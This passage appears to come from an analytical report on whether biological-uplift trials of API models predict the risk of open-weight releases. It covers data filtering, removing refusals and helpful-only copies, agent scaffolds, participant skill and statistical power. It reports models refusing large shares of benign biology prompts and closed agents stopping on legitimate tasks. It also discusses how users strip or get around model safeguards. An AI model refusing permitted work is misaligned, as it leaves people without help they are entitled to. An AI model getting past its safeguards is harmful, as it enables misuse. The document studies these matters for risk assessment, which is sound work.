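OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict these results. The company cut the amount of material it used from several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company hadn't cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals wouldn't affect the scores. In biology, gpt-oss scored about as well as its general ability would predict, which suggests that the missing data made little difference.

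Both findings can be true because halving a body of text is very different from removing a topic. The same fact usually appears in many documents. Suppose it appears in 20, and a developer keeps each document with a probability of one half. The chance that all 20 disappear is

(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, and on average the model still sees the fact ten times. A filter that finds and removes 19 of the 20 leaves one. A filter that finds them all leaves none, and the model can then only infer the fact or look it up. Halving would be more effective for a fact that appears in a single document, since it has an even chance of disappearing. Benchmarks that draw on widely published biology contain few such facts.

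OpenAI also filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss. But the comparison with o4-mini concerned the halving, so it doesn't measure how well that filter worked. Wallace and colleagues don't rule out that restoring the filtered documents would raise the model's scores.

The two studies also differed in what they tested. O'Brien and colleagues asked small models factual questions and gave them no tools. OpenAI tested a model 17 times as large, and many of its questions required reasoning about an experiment that had gone wrong. A large model can infer some of what its training data left out, so the same gap may lower its scores less. OpenAI's comparison is also weaker evidence about data, because its two models differed in many ways, any of which could have hidden an effect, while O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data.

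Wallace and colleagues found that having half the biology data did little harm to performance, and they cautiously suggest that attackers might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. This is plausible for more text of the same kind, but it doesn't follow for material that a filter removed entirely, because the first few documents of that material could teach the model something new.

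No one has yet shown that filtering works as well in a model the size of Kimi K3 as it did in one with 6.9 billion parameters. Thinking Machines Lab describes data curation to reduce dangerous capabilities as an open research question. If filtering does work at that scale, API trials would tend to overstate the uplift from a filtered open-weight model, since participants used models with more of the relevant knowledge. The overstatement would be smaller for users who give the filtered model a good search tool.

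### Which trials the removal of refusals affects

Removing refusals matters most for trials in which the models often refused. The clearest example is the retest in the Amazon and Nemesys study, because users with the weights could try to undo the changes made to the model before the retest. RAND's 2023 exercise is another example, though its models may have had too little knowledge to help much anyway. Removing refusals would probably have little effect on the results of the study by Zhang and colleagues, because its participants seldom complained of refusals.

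The trial by Hong and colleagues, in which the classifiers were already off, should change even less. OpenAI's model card offers some support for this view. An outside reviewer had proposed calculating how much help open-weight models could add on questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI declined because, in its past testing, closed models had already answered all the harmless stand-in tasks except Gryphon Free Response. If closed models of mid-2025 rarely refused such tasks, an altered copy would have answered few more of them.

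The same design might not work with newer models. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the benign biology prompts and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Some of these refusals may have come from a classifier instead of the model. But if most came from the model, Opus 4.7 would still refuse a large share of novices' harmless questions in a repeat of the laboratory trial with only the classifiers switched off. The trial would then understate how much an unrestricted model could help them. To avoid this, the researchers would need a helpful-only version.

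Testing a model with its safeguards switched off does not show how much skill fine-tuning could add. None of the published trials gave participants a model fine-tuned to be better at the task. This omission probably made little difference for gpt-oss in 2025, since most of its gain in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. It could matter much more for a stronger model, or one that a well-funded company has retrained for laboratory work, even if the models in the trial refused nothing.

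## Tools and scaffolding

The fourth premise of the reassuring argument is that users of the released model will have no better tools than the trial's participants had. Checking this premise requires knowing what software can add to a model and how much of that benefit the participants had.

### What a scaffold does

A language model by itself only generates text. A scaffold is a program that acts on what the model writes. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as a search query or code to run. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or messages. People usually call a model running in such a loop an agent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the capability of a biological AI system depends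 partly on this software.

Different tools make up for different weaknesses in a model. Search finds facts the model never learned, and running code gives exact answers where the model might guess. Specialist software does jobs that a general model does badly, such as predicting a protein's structure. A file of notes carries information from one session to the next, and a second model can check the first one's work.

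A scaffold can also simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. The extra attempts only help if a person or program can identify which one succeeded. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a novice may not be able to tell which of ten explanations for dying cells is right.

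Feedback seems to have helped in one experiment reported in *ABC-Bench*, a set of biology tasks for agents (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's o4-mini wrote programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. When a program failed to load, a human assistant gave the model the exact error message, and the model consistently fixed the problem in one step. All three runs of the experiment produced the intended DNA.

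The success rate was higher than in the team's computer simulations, where the model could check its own work but did not always do so thoroughly. Liu and colleagues suspect that this incomplete checking explains the difference. If so, a scaffold that always returned the errors would have raised the simulation scores without any change to the model. But the robot and the instructions also differed between the two settings, so the explanation is unproven.

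### What participants had

In the chat-based trials, participants did by hand most of what a scaffold does automatically.

| Part of a scaffold | What participants had |
|---|---|
| Search | Ordinary web search; also Gemini Deep Research in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and a deep research mode at Los Alamos |
| Running code | Built into the model's tools in Meta's 2024 exercise; the other trials don't describe it |
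| Specialist biology software run by the model | None described |
| Memory | Participants' own notes |
| Repeated attempts | Participants had to ask again |
| Several models checking one another | Participants could compare models' answers themselves in the two largest studies of novices |

Doing this by hand is slow. Participants with models in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues averaged 23 prompts a day, and an agent can call a model that many times in a few minutes. Doing it by hand also takes judgement. About half of the participants with models in the study by Zhang and colleagues expressed uncertainty when different models gave different answers.

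No published trial appears to have given novices an agent and compared them with people who had only chat or search.

### Are tools part of the form of access?

Differences in tools and scaffolding mostly don't prevent findings about API models from applying to open-weight ones, because the same scaffold can usually run either kind. In a 2026 RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues tested four closed and three open-weight models in the same agent software. They used all seven through an API, with a hosting company running the open-weight ones. On 32 questions about which biology program suits a given function, they found no appreciable difference between open and closed models. Six of the seven scored above 80% when the questions were multiple-choice.

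The closed and open-weight models differed most clearly in how often they refused. When a task involved some risk, the closed models often declined or a content filter stopped them, while the open-weight models seldom declined. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 stopped so often that the researchers could not properly test them on one of the study's two programs.

Refusals can do more damage to an agent's work than to a conversation, because a long task gives the model many chances to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 2% of requests at random. A person with one question gets an answer 98% of the time. An agent that needs 50 answers in a row gets through without a refusal only

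0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time. The software that Lee and colleagues used ended an attempt at the first refusal. A real user could restart or work around the missing step, so the example exaggerates the loss. Still, removing refusals could matter much more for agents than the chat-based trials suggest.

Some uses of a scaffold depend on having the weights. An agent's long series of requests may show an API provider more about the user's aim than a single question, so running unmonitored matters more for an agent than for a chat. The owner of a private copy can also let an agent keep trying for weeks, limited only by hardware and electricity, whereas a provider charges for each attempt and can cap use.

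Someone who has a model's weights can train it to use a particular tool better, as OpenAI did with browsing in its gpt-oss study. An API user can do this only if the provider offers suitable fine-tuning.

In the total change between a trial and a release, search, code and specialist software count as tools, unlimited retries count as access, and training a model to use a tool counts as a change of model.

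### When the closed service has the better tools

People who download a model may have worse tools than API users. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) points out that a developer's service can provide uplift even to someone who already has the same weights, because the service may run faster or come with better tools. In its hypothetical example, a person's own computer produces about one token per second and the service produces 100.

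The longest task in the study by Zhang and colleagues had a 13-hour limit. In that time, the slow computer could produce about 47,000 tokens and the service about 4.7 million. The difference would be an inconvenience for a short answer, but an agent that has to read papers, write code and try again might not finish on the slow computer. A user could still wait if they had no deadline, or rent faster hardware if they had the money.

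Gemini Deep Research, for example, is part of a closed service, so a person who only downloads a model would have to find or build a substitute. If Deep Research accounted for much of the novices' gain, the study overstates what a downloaded model of equal ability would have done for them. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from the tool, so the size of any overstatement is unknown. It would be smaller for a downloader who also has an account with a closed service.

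A missing tool doesn't always matter. None of the open-weight models in the RAND study had built-in web search, so the researchers connected them to Google's. They estimated that differences in search had very little effect on tasks in which agents ran biology programs, because the agents already had the files they needed. Search would probably matter more when a user starts with only a question.

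### Models alone against novices with models

Zhang and colleagues also tested the models without a human, and on several tests the models did better alone.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |

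On the molecular biology test, experts without AI scored 0.325. The novices scored lower, even though they had access to models that could beat the experts. This may be partly because they did not know when to trust a model. Most of them tried to verify its answers, but novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

The figures of 0.492 and 0.605 appear to be the scores of the best single model. A novice could not have known in advance which model that was, so copying a model's answers would probably have produced lower scores than these. But the models answered these questions from a single prompt, without tools or a second attempt, and a good scaffold might have raised their scores.

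The exceptions don't clearly show that a novice adds something. On the pathogen test, novices beat the models' average by only 0.002. On Humanity's Last Exam, they beat even the best model, which the researchers take as a sign that people and models work well together on open-ended questions. But novices could search the web and the models could not. A few participants also found some exam questions online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early.

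Novices also beat the average model on Long-Form Virology, but the researchers scored each refusal as zero, so the models' average is a poor measure of how well they could do the task.

The results on molecular biology and LAB-Bench suggest that software could raise novices' scores without a better model. The software could put each question to several models, compare their answers, run whatever checks are possible and return one result, so the user would have to make fewer judgements that require biology knowledge. A trial of chat products may therefore understate how much the same models could help the same people with better software.

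Better software would help users of both closed and open-weight models. But developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so the fourth premise also has to hold for software written after the release.

Handing the work to an agent doesn't always improve the result. One ABC-Bench task is to design a way to divide a DNA sequence into fragments. Zhang and colleagues gave it to participants who could program, and those with models scored 0.778, against 0.167 for those without. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 on this task as an agent working alone, and Claude Opus 4 scored 0.71 on the attempts it didn't refuse. The two studies may have set up the task differently, so small gaps between their scores mean little. But the comparison suggests that people with a relevant skill may come closer to a model's own score than the non-scientists did on the molecular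 biology test.

### Coding agents and specialist software

Researchers used to divide the biological risks of AI between two kinds of system. Chatbots might help novices by explaining existing knowledge, while models trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, might help experts design something new. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, GovAI, 2026) argues that agents are blurring this division.

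Specialist biology software often has no simple interface. Users have to install it, prepare the data, choose settings and make sense of error messages. An agent that can write code can do much of this from a request in plain English, so less experienced people can use the software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that agents make specialised tools more accessible to less skilled people. Experts can use the same agents to test many more designs. Agents may also help people adapt specialist models or build new ones.

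If this argument is right, a trial of novices with chatbots leaves out the help that only an agent can give, such as running a program rather than explaining how to run it. Agents may also benefit different users, because an expert who learns little from a chatbot could still save weeks of work with an agent.

The main uncertainty is whether software skill is the limiting factor. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train, while the database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion. If data of that kind is the limiting factor instead, making programming easier will add little. They think data may be a strong bottleneck, but that its importance probably varies by problem.

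Their own case study is the closest thing to a 2026 trial with agents. One of the three, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology, used a coding agent to complete a specialist modelling task in a weekend. The study had one participant and no control group, so it shows that someone with that background can do the task with an agent, but not how much the agent helped. They acknowledge that a precise claim would need a formal study with treatment and control groups.

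Tests of agents working alone suggest they can operate specialist software, but not reliably. Most agents that attempted RAND's tasks could run the two biology programs, but few did so correctly every time. Many failures came from a single mistake in handling data. Giving an agent more biological detail did not consistently help.

Lee and colleagues think a person supervising the agent would catch many of these mistakes, even without knowing the program. This may be consistent with the finding that novices did worse than models alone, because noticing that an agent has skipped a step may require only care, while judging an answer about molecular biology requires knowledge of the subject. The researchers did not test their suggestion, but a trial with novices could.

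Open-weight agents already do well on some biology tasks. On ABC-Bench, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 on designing DNA fragments and 0.73 on programming the laboratory robot. Biologists with programming experience averaged 0.33 and 0.20, although Liu and colleagues note that they might have done better with their usual tools than by writing code. The best closed models got perfect scores on both tasks. None of these tests compared the same model with and without its tools, so the scores show how well the model and tools perform together but not how much the tools contributed.

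### Would agents help in the laboratory?

The laboratory trial gives some reason to think so. According to Hong and colleagues, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with DNA assembly, which required the models to analyse sequences. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. A scaffold that ran sequence software and checked each request against the inventory might have prevented some of these errors. Hong and colleagues mention a newer system, Biomni Lab, that makes far fewer mistakes in sequence analysis.

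But a correct plan is only part of laboratory work. Suppose 30% of novices arrive at a workable plan, and 20% of those with a workable plan can carry it out. The overall success rate is

0.30 × 0.20 = 6%

Software that gave everyone a workable plan without improving their bench skills would more than triple the success rate, to 20%, but four in five would still fail. A computer test has no bench step, so better planning raises the score directly.

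An agent might also help with the practical work, for example by examining photographs of cells and suggesting what went wrong. The trial provides little evidence on this. Participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. However, struggling participants may have asked for more help, which could hide a benefit. The estimates are also imprecise. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73).

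Robots could take over some of the handwork. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, though, a person still had to set up the robot, tell the model where the materials were and test the product. The robot also performed only one step of a much longer process. Most novices don't have such a robot.

For these reasons, the performance gap between models alone and assisted novices can't be used to predict laboratory results. Zhang and colleagues call it an urgent open question whether performance on digital tasks transfers to the laboratory. A new laboratory trial could begin to answer it by adding a third group that uses an agent built on the same models the second group uses through chat. Since the second and third groups would have the same models and refusals, a difference between their results would show what the scaffold added.

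## Who takes part and who would misuse the model

Good software can make up for some of what a user doesn't know, but a trial's result still depends on who takes part. The reassuring argument needs the people who use the released model to be no more skilled than the trial's participants. Three kinds of skill matter here:

- Field knowledge is knowledge of the dangerous subject, including practical experience in a laboratory.
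- Elicitation skill is the ability to get good answers from a model, for example by breaking up a problem or uploading a useful photograph.
- Engineering skill is the ability to alter a model's weights and run the result.

Participants in an API trial need only field knowledge and elicitation skill, because the developer sets up and runs the model. Someone who wants an open-weight model without refusals also needs engineering skill, or help from someone who has it.

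A person who can retrain a model has probably spent a lot of time using models and is probably better than most people at prompting them. If everyone had to alter their own copy, altered models would have fewer but more capable users than a chat product, and a trial of undergraduates would represent those users badly.

### Does engineering skill keep novices out?

Novices who can't fine-tune an open-weight model can still avoid the refusals they would meet in a closed one, because they can use copies that other people have altered and then shared or hosted. Using a hosted copy only involves typing into a chat window, so it takes no more engineering skill than a trial participant needs.

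The need for engineering skill still gives some protection. Hobbyists have reasons to make and share copies that merely don't refuse, because such copies have many harmless uses. Copies trained to be better at dangerous biology have fewer, so a novice is less likely to find one ready-made. A novice who finds an altered copy may also be unable to tell whether the alteration damaged it. Anyone who hosts an altered copy for others can keep logs and ban customers, which restores some of the protections of API access. How much these obstacles matter depends on how widely people share and host altered copies of the best models, which is hard to measure from outside.

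AI agents may also lower the skill needed to remove a model's safeguards. Righetti and colleagues suggest that agents could help more people do this to models trained on biological data, for example by making it easier to retrain a model on material its developers had left out. Agents could presumably do the same for language models.

When a developer gives participants a helpful-only model, it has already done the engineering for them. Such a trial fairly closely imitates a novice or biologist using a copy that someone else altered. It doesn't cover people who can keep improving the copy themselves.

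### How novices used the models

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives the most detail on elicitation skill. Everyone received training in language models beforehand, but it used generic exercises and didn't cover the study's tasks. Use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person.

By the published count, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. They missed an obvious use, such as asking about a photograph of unhealthy cells or an unfamiliar machine. The true share may be lower, because the researchers couldn't export files from Claude and the count covers only the OpenAI and Google models.

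Neither heavier model use nor more images predicted success at growing cells (for images, the odds ratio was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 1.52). Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over time, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

The participants may have used the models poorly, in which case better training would have produced more uplift. Or the models may have had little to offer for hands-on work, which people may learn more easily from video than from text. The lack of a link between use and success fits the second explanation slightly better, but token count is a poor measure of skill, since one precise question may get more help than fifty vague ones. As METR notes, a trial like this measures the combined effect of what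 the model can do and how well people use it. Separating the two would require another group with the same models and much better training.

Hong and colleagues also checked whether the models' effect on participants' success at growing cells depended on their biology experience, earlier use of language models or nonverbal reasoning, and found no significant differences. This is weak evidence about trained biologists, because the trial had none, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience.

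Half of the participants, however, came from biological fields, and about a third came from other scientific or technical ones. Their inexperience was mainly in laboratory work, whereas the novices who answered most of the question sets in the study by Zhang and colleagues also lacked scientific training.

### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with separate groups of trained biologists and students. The trial tested GPT-4, a 2023 model, without browsing or other tools, so its results are out of date. Its design is still useful because it shows how easily a study can confound expertise with access.

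OpenAI recruited 50 experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, half had the internet alone and half also had GPT-4. Participants answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that experts benefit more from a model than students do.

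The trouble is that the two groups used different models. OpenAI gave the experts a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing and gave the students the standard version. The study therefore filled only two of the four cells needed to compare the groups:

| Gain in accuracy | Standard GPT-4 | Research version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Not tested | 0.88 |
| Students | 0.25 | Not tested |

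The experts' larger gain could come from their knowledge, their version of the model, or both. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. If each refusal had removed all the help in that conversation, the students' gain without refusals would have been 0.25 / 0.90, or about 0.28, still far below the experts' 0.88.

But refusals can hinder users in ways beyond withholding an answer. OpenAI observed that students spent a "non-trivial amount of time" trying to get around the safeguards, and some may have avoided questions they expected the model to refuse. The research version's answers also differed in style. In one example it listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10, and a longer list is more likely to include an item on the grader's list.

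The students were probably also better at elicitation, since about half of them used language models every day and very few of the experts did. OpenAI rightly declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups, because the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended. The difference in models is an even stronger reason for caution.

### Anthropic's trials with trained biologists

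Anthropic has since run several trials with biologists who have doctorates or similar training but no background in biological weapons or defence. In one series, participants wrote a complete laboratory protocol for making a virus that is difficult to produce. Graders scored each protocol and counted how many of 18 critical failures it contained, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

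In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that biologists with the model averaged 0.668, or 1.97 times the score of those with only the internet, which implies that the control group averaged about 0.34. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. If the control group had averaged 0.33, the ratio would have been 2.02. With 10 people in one arm and 11 in the other, such a small difference could easily be chance, so it would be unwise to put much weight on the ratio being just below 2.

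The Claude Mythos Preview card from April 2026 gives results for this trial and a later one. Anthropic allowed 16 hours of work in each.

| Group | Number | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, without a biologist | 5 runs | 4.0 |

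The Opus 4.5 card gives 5.8 for the first group. The later trial's control group had six people. Protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than the control group's, but none was complete. The best had two critical failures, and all but two of the protocols had at least four.

The newer Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, perhaps because its users had to fit their hours into three days instead of four, or because the groups were small. The comparison with Mythos Preview may also share a flaw with OpenAI's study. The card labels the Mythos Preview copy as helpful-only but doesn't label the Opus 4.6 copy that way. If Opus 4.6 still had its refusal training, some of the improvement with Mythos Preview could have come from its lack of refusals.

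The agent did about as well as the biologists who had the same model. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that models alone sometimes beat novices with models, but these biologists had advanced training. On a written task outside their speciality, they may have added little to what the model could achieve with good tools, though five runs are too few to be confident of that.

In a second trial with Mythos Preview, ten biologists had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. Anthropic separately asked specialists in virology and defence to test the model, and they generally reached plans that they themselves rated as largely feasible. The specialists' knowledge may explain much of that difference,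 since Anthropic assumes that such experts could already find a credible route without the model.

### Specialists and generalists

In June 2026, the card for Claude Mythos 5 described an exercise that came closer to separating field knowledge from elicitation skill. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and gave the pairs 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, two of them world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists.

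Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs. Anthropic suggests that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but if specialist knowledge made no difference at all and the ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five:

(3/6) × (2/5) = 1/5

The same result would also be possible if specialists had a small advantage.

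A repeat with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September supports that more cautious reading. Anthropic reports that two specialist pairs scored slightly higher than three generalist pairs, although one generalist pair beat a specialist pair on every measure. The specialists noticed technical details that the model missed, such as a trade-off between resistance genes.

Every pair in both exercises had the model, so neither exercise measured uplift directly. Graders of the first exercise estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no control group attempted it that way. Every biologist also worked with a language-model expert, so the exercises can't show how much those experts contributed. The task was also defensive, and generalists with doctorates are far from novices.

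In another Mythos 5 trial, Anthropic combined skills more deliberately. It formed five teams of three with scientific, language-model and operational expertise, and asked them to plan a catastrophic attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps. A real group could also recruit someone with engineering skill, so the relevant question for open weights is whether the group as a whole has each skill.

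### Are novices or experts the greater concern?

People disagree about which group uplift studies should focus on. The case for novices starts from numbers. For any group,

expected extra successes = people in the group × share who try × uplift

Suppose a country has 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have a doctorate in biology, and one in a million people, with or without the doctorate, would attempt an attack. The expected number of attackers would be about 300 novices and 0.2 experts. A model that raised the experts' success rate by 100 percentage points would add 0.2 expected successes, and one that raised the novices' rate by less than 0.07 points would add as many.

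The case for studying experts is that novices may gain almost nothing until models are much better. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If a model raises a novice's chance at each step from 30% to 40%, the chance of completing all ten rises from about 0.0006% to 0.01%. Across 300 expected attempts by novices, that adds about 0.03 expected successes. If the model raises an expert's chance at each step from 90% to 95%, the overall chance rises from 35% to 60%. Across 0.2 expected attempts by experts, that adds 0.05 expected successes, so experts matter more in this example. But if the model raises novices to 50% at each step, they add about 0.3 expected successes, six times as many as the experts.

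So the argument depends heavily on how close novices are to completing the whole process, which nobody knows precisely. It also depends on experts being no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack. Those who focus on experts point out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees, and that US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior biodefence researcher. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they make it hard to treat experts as a negligible risk.

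Advocates of expert trials also argue that these trials give earlier warning. People who can ask good questions and recognise wrong answers will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. By the time a trial finds that novices can complete the work, people with some training may have had useful help from models for years. The objection is that experts have less to learn. The people who gain most may be those in between, who have enough training to judge an answer but lack some knowledge that the model can supply.

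The evidence is mixed on whether models help novices or experts more. Testers of Mythos Preview found that it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may just not notice errors outside their own field. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it performed better for users with more expertise. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. A model could therefore give a less knowledgeable user more new information and still leave that user further from a workable plan.

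Anthropic has shifted the focus of its assessments towards experts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing, notes that the company already treats several models as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical backgrounds. The company's assessment therefore concentrates on whether a model could replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judges that the model gives limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but is less certain about people who already have expertise.

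An argument that an open-weight release adds little misuse risk has to cover everyone who can get the model. A trial that finds little uplift among novices can't support that argument alone, even if novices are the greater concern, because people with training can download the same files. An early warning from experts is also more useful before the release than afterward, when nobody can recall the copies.

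### Pay, motivation and deadlines

Participants differ from real attackers in more than skill. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study protocol. An earlier Anthropic trial had groups of 8 to 10 people and a two-day limit. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists its participants as contracted through the companies Sepal AI and Mercor. It lists no such trial by DeepSeek or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which both publish model weights.

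A paid volunteer has much less reason to persist than someone determined to cause harm. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. A determined person might keep trying after failures and would have more reason to learn how to use the models well. But motivation would raise success rates both with and without a model, so whether uplift would rise or fall depends on which arm benefits more.

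The conditions of a trial can also make the work harder or easier than it would be outside. Participants in the laboratory trial couldn't study the tasks at home, post questions on forums or email anyone for advice. A real attacker could do all three, though asking for help might attract attention. But the researchers also supplied a stocked laboratory and divided the process into separate tasks, while an attacker would have to find equipment and materials and connect the steps.

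A trial's time limit can change how much uplift it measures. Suppose everyone with a model finishes a task on day 24 and everyone without one finishes on day 30. A trial that ends on day 27 will show an uplift of 100 percentage points in completion rate, and one that ends on day 40 will show none. This matters for the laboratory trial because participants with models finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. An attacker with no deadline might gain only those six days, while one who needed to finish quickly might succeed only because of the model.

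More time could also have the opposite effect, because people could learn to use the model or correct its mistakes. Anthropic's virus protocol trials provide limited evidence of how much time matters to the comparison. The control group had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial. Dividing each assisted group's score by the reported uplift gives average control scores of about 0.27 and 0.34, respectively. Anthropic therefore compared each model with its own control group.

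OpenAI's five-hour limit seems to have mattered less. Only 2 of the 100 participants failed to finish in time, and the median time was about three hours. People who stop two hours early probably need a stronger reason to improve their answers more than they need a longer session.

### Experts at the bench

As of December 2026, no published wet-lab trial appears to have measured how much a language model helps trained biologists. The laboratory trials tested novices, and the trials with biologists tested written plans rather than laboratory work.

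A novice trial might greatly understate that combination. In the earlier example, software raised the share of novices with a workable plan from 30% to 100%, but only 20% of those with a plan could carry it out, so the success rate rose by 14 points. If 80% could carry it out, the same improvement would add 56 points. But experts would probably start with better plans. If 80% of them had a workable plan without the model, raising that share to 100% would add only 16 points, about the same as for novices. Only a trial can show whether the real gain is closer to 16 points or 56.

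METR expects trials of expert teams to be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research with dangerous applications needs closer oversight. Experts also differ widely from one another, so random assignment could easily put the better ones in one arm. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each expert do two similar harmless tasks, one with the model and one without it, in random order. If they used a helpful-only model, the result would also apply fairly directly to biologists who obtain an altered copy of an open-weight model of similar ability.

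## What the trials had the statistical power to find

The last premise of the reassuring argument is that the trial could have detected an effect large enough to matter. That depends on its statistical power, the chance that a study gets a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so it would have missed such an effect about two times in three.

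"No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence of no difference. Suppose a reader initially thinks that doubled odds and no effect are equally likely. A nonsignificant result occurs 64% of the time if the odds double and about 95% of the time if there is no effect. A reader who learns only that the result was nonsignificant should still give doubled odds a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40%. It is better to look at the actual counts and the range of effects they allow, because the counts are more informative than the significance verdict.

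### How the laboratory trial lost its power

Hong and colleagues planned for a large effect. They assumed that 18.8% of people with search alone and 40.4% of people with models would complete the three core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per arm would give 90% power. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the same two groups. Even if these predictions had been right, the power would have been only a little over 75%.

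The actual completion rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The planners expected 53% of the control arm to succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. But they expected 58.5% to succeed at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production, and only 18% and 12% did.

A trial in which nearly everyone fails provides little information about what helps people succeed. Five controls succeeded, so the model arm would have needed 13 successes out of 77 for a significant result, and it had four. The trial would have had 80% power only if models raised the true completion rate from 6.6% to at least about 20%.

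Hong and colleagues report power of 36% to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. Both figures depend on the trial's use of a one-sided test, which tests only for a benefit and requires less evidence to find one. With the more usual two-sided test, the power for an odds ratio of 2 would have been nearer 23%.

The confidence interval for the difference between the arms runs from a completion rate about 10 percentage points lower with models to one about 7 points higher. The results are therefore compatible with models doubling the control arm's 6.6% rate to 13%, but not with models tripling it. The interval for the risk ratio, calculated from the same counts, reached 2.62. Multiplying 6.6% by 2.62 gives a completion rate of about 17% with models, which is somewhat too high because the control rate is uncertain too, and a ratio that large fits the data best if the true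 control rate was below 6.6%.

### What pooling the tasks adds

The five tasks separately produced many more successes than the core sequence did. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five and estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). The same statistical model gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for the core sequence. It puts the probability that AI models help with a typical task at 85.5%, which leaves about a one in seven chance that they make no difference or hinder.

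The method, partial pooling, treats the effects on the five tasks as related, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws on data from the others and moves towards the average. It also includes a skill level for each participant, so one able person who passes four tasks doesn't count as four independent pieces of evidence.

Pooling assumes that the tasks are alike enough for results in cell culture to be informative about DNA assembly. The models' frequent errors with DNA sequences cast some doubt on this. Five tasks are also too few to show reliably how much the effect varies from task to task, so the upper limit of 2.62 depends partly on what the researchers assumed about that variation before fitting the statistical model.

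An analysis chosen after seeing the data deserves less weight, because researchers have many reasonable analyses to choose from and may unintentionally let the results guide the choice. Here it deserves only slightly less, because Hong and colleagues fitted four models and picked the one that best predicted held-out data, and the other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The figure of 1.42 is a good best guess, and the next trial could test it. But a government that wanted to permit a release because uplift is below some limit would need stronger evidence than an upper bound the researchers had not planned to calculate.

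### The same reading of smaller trials

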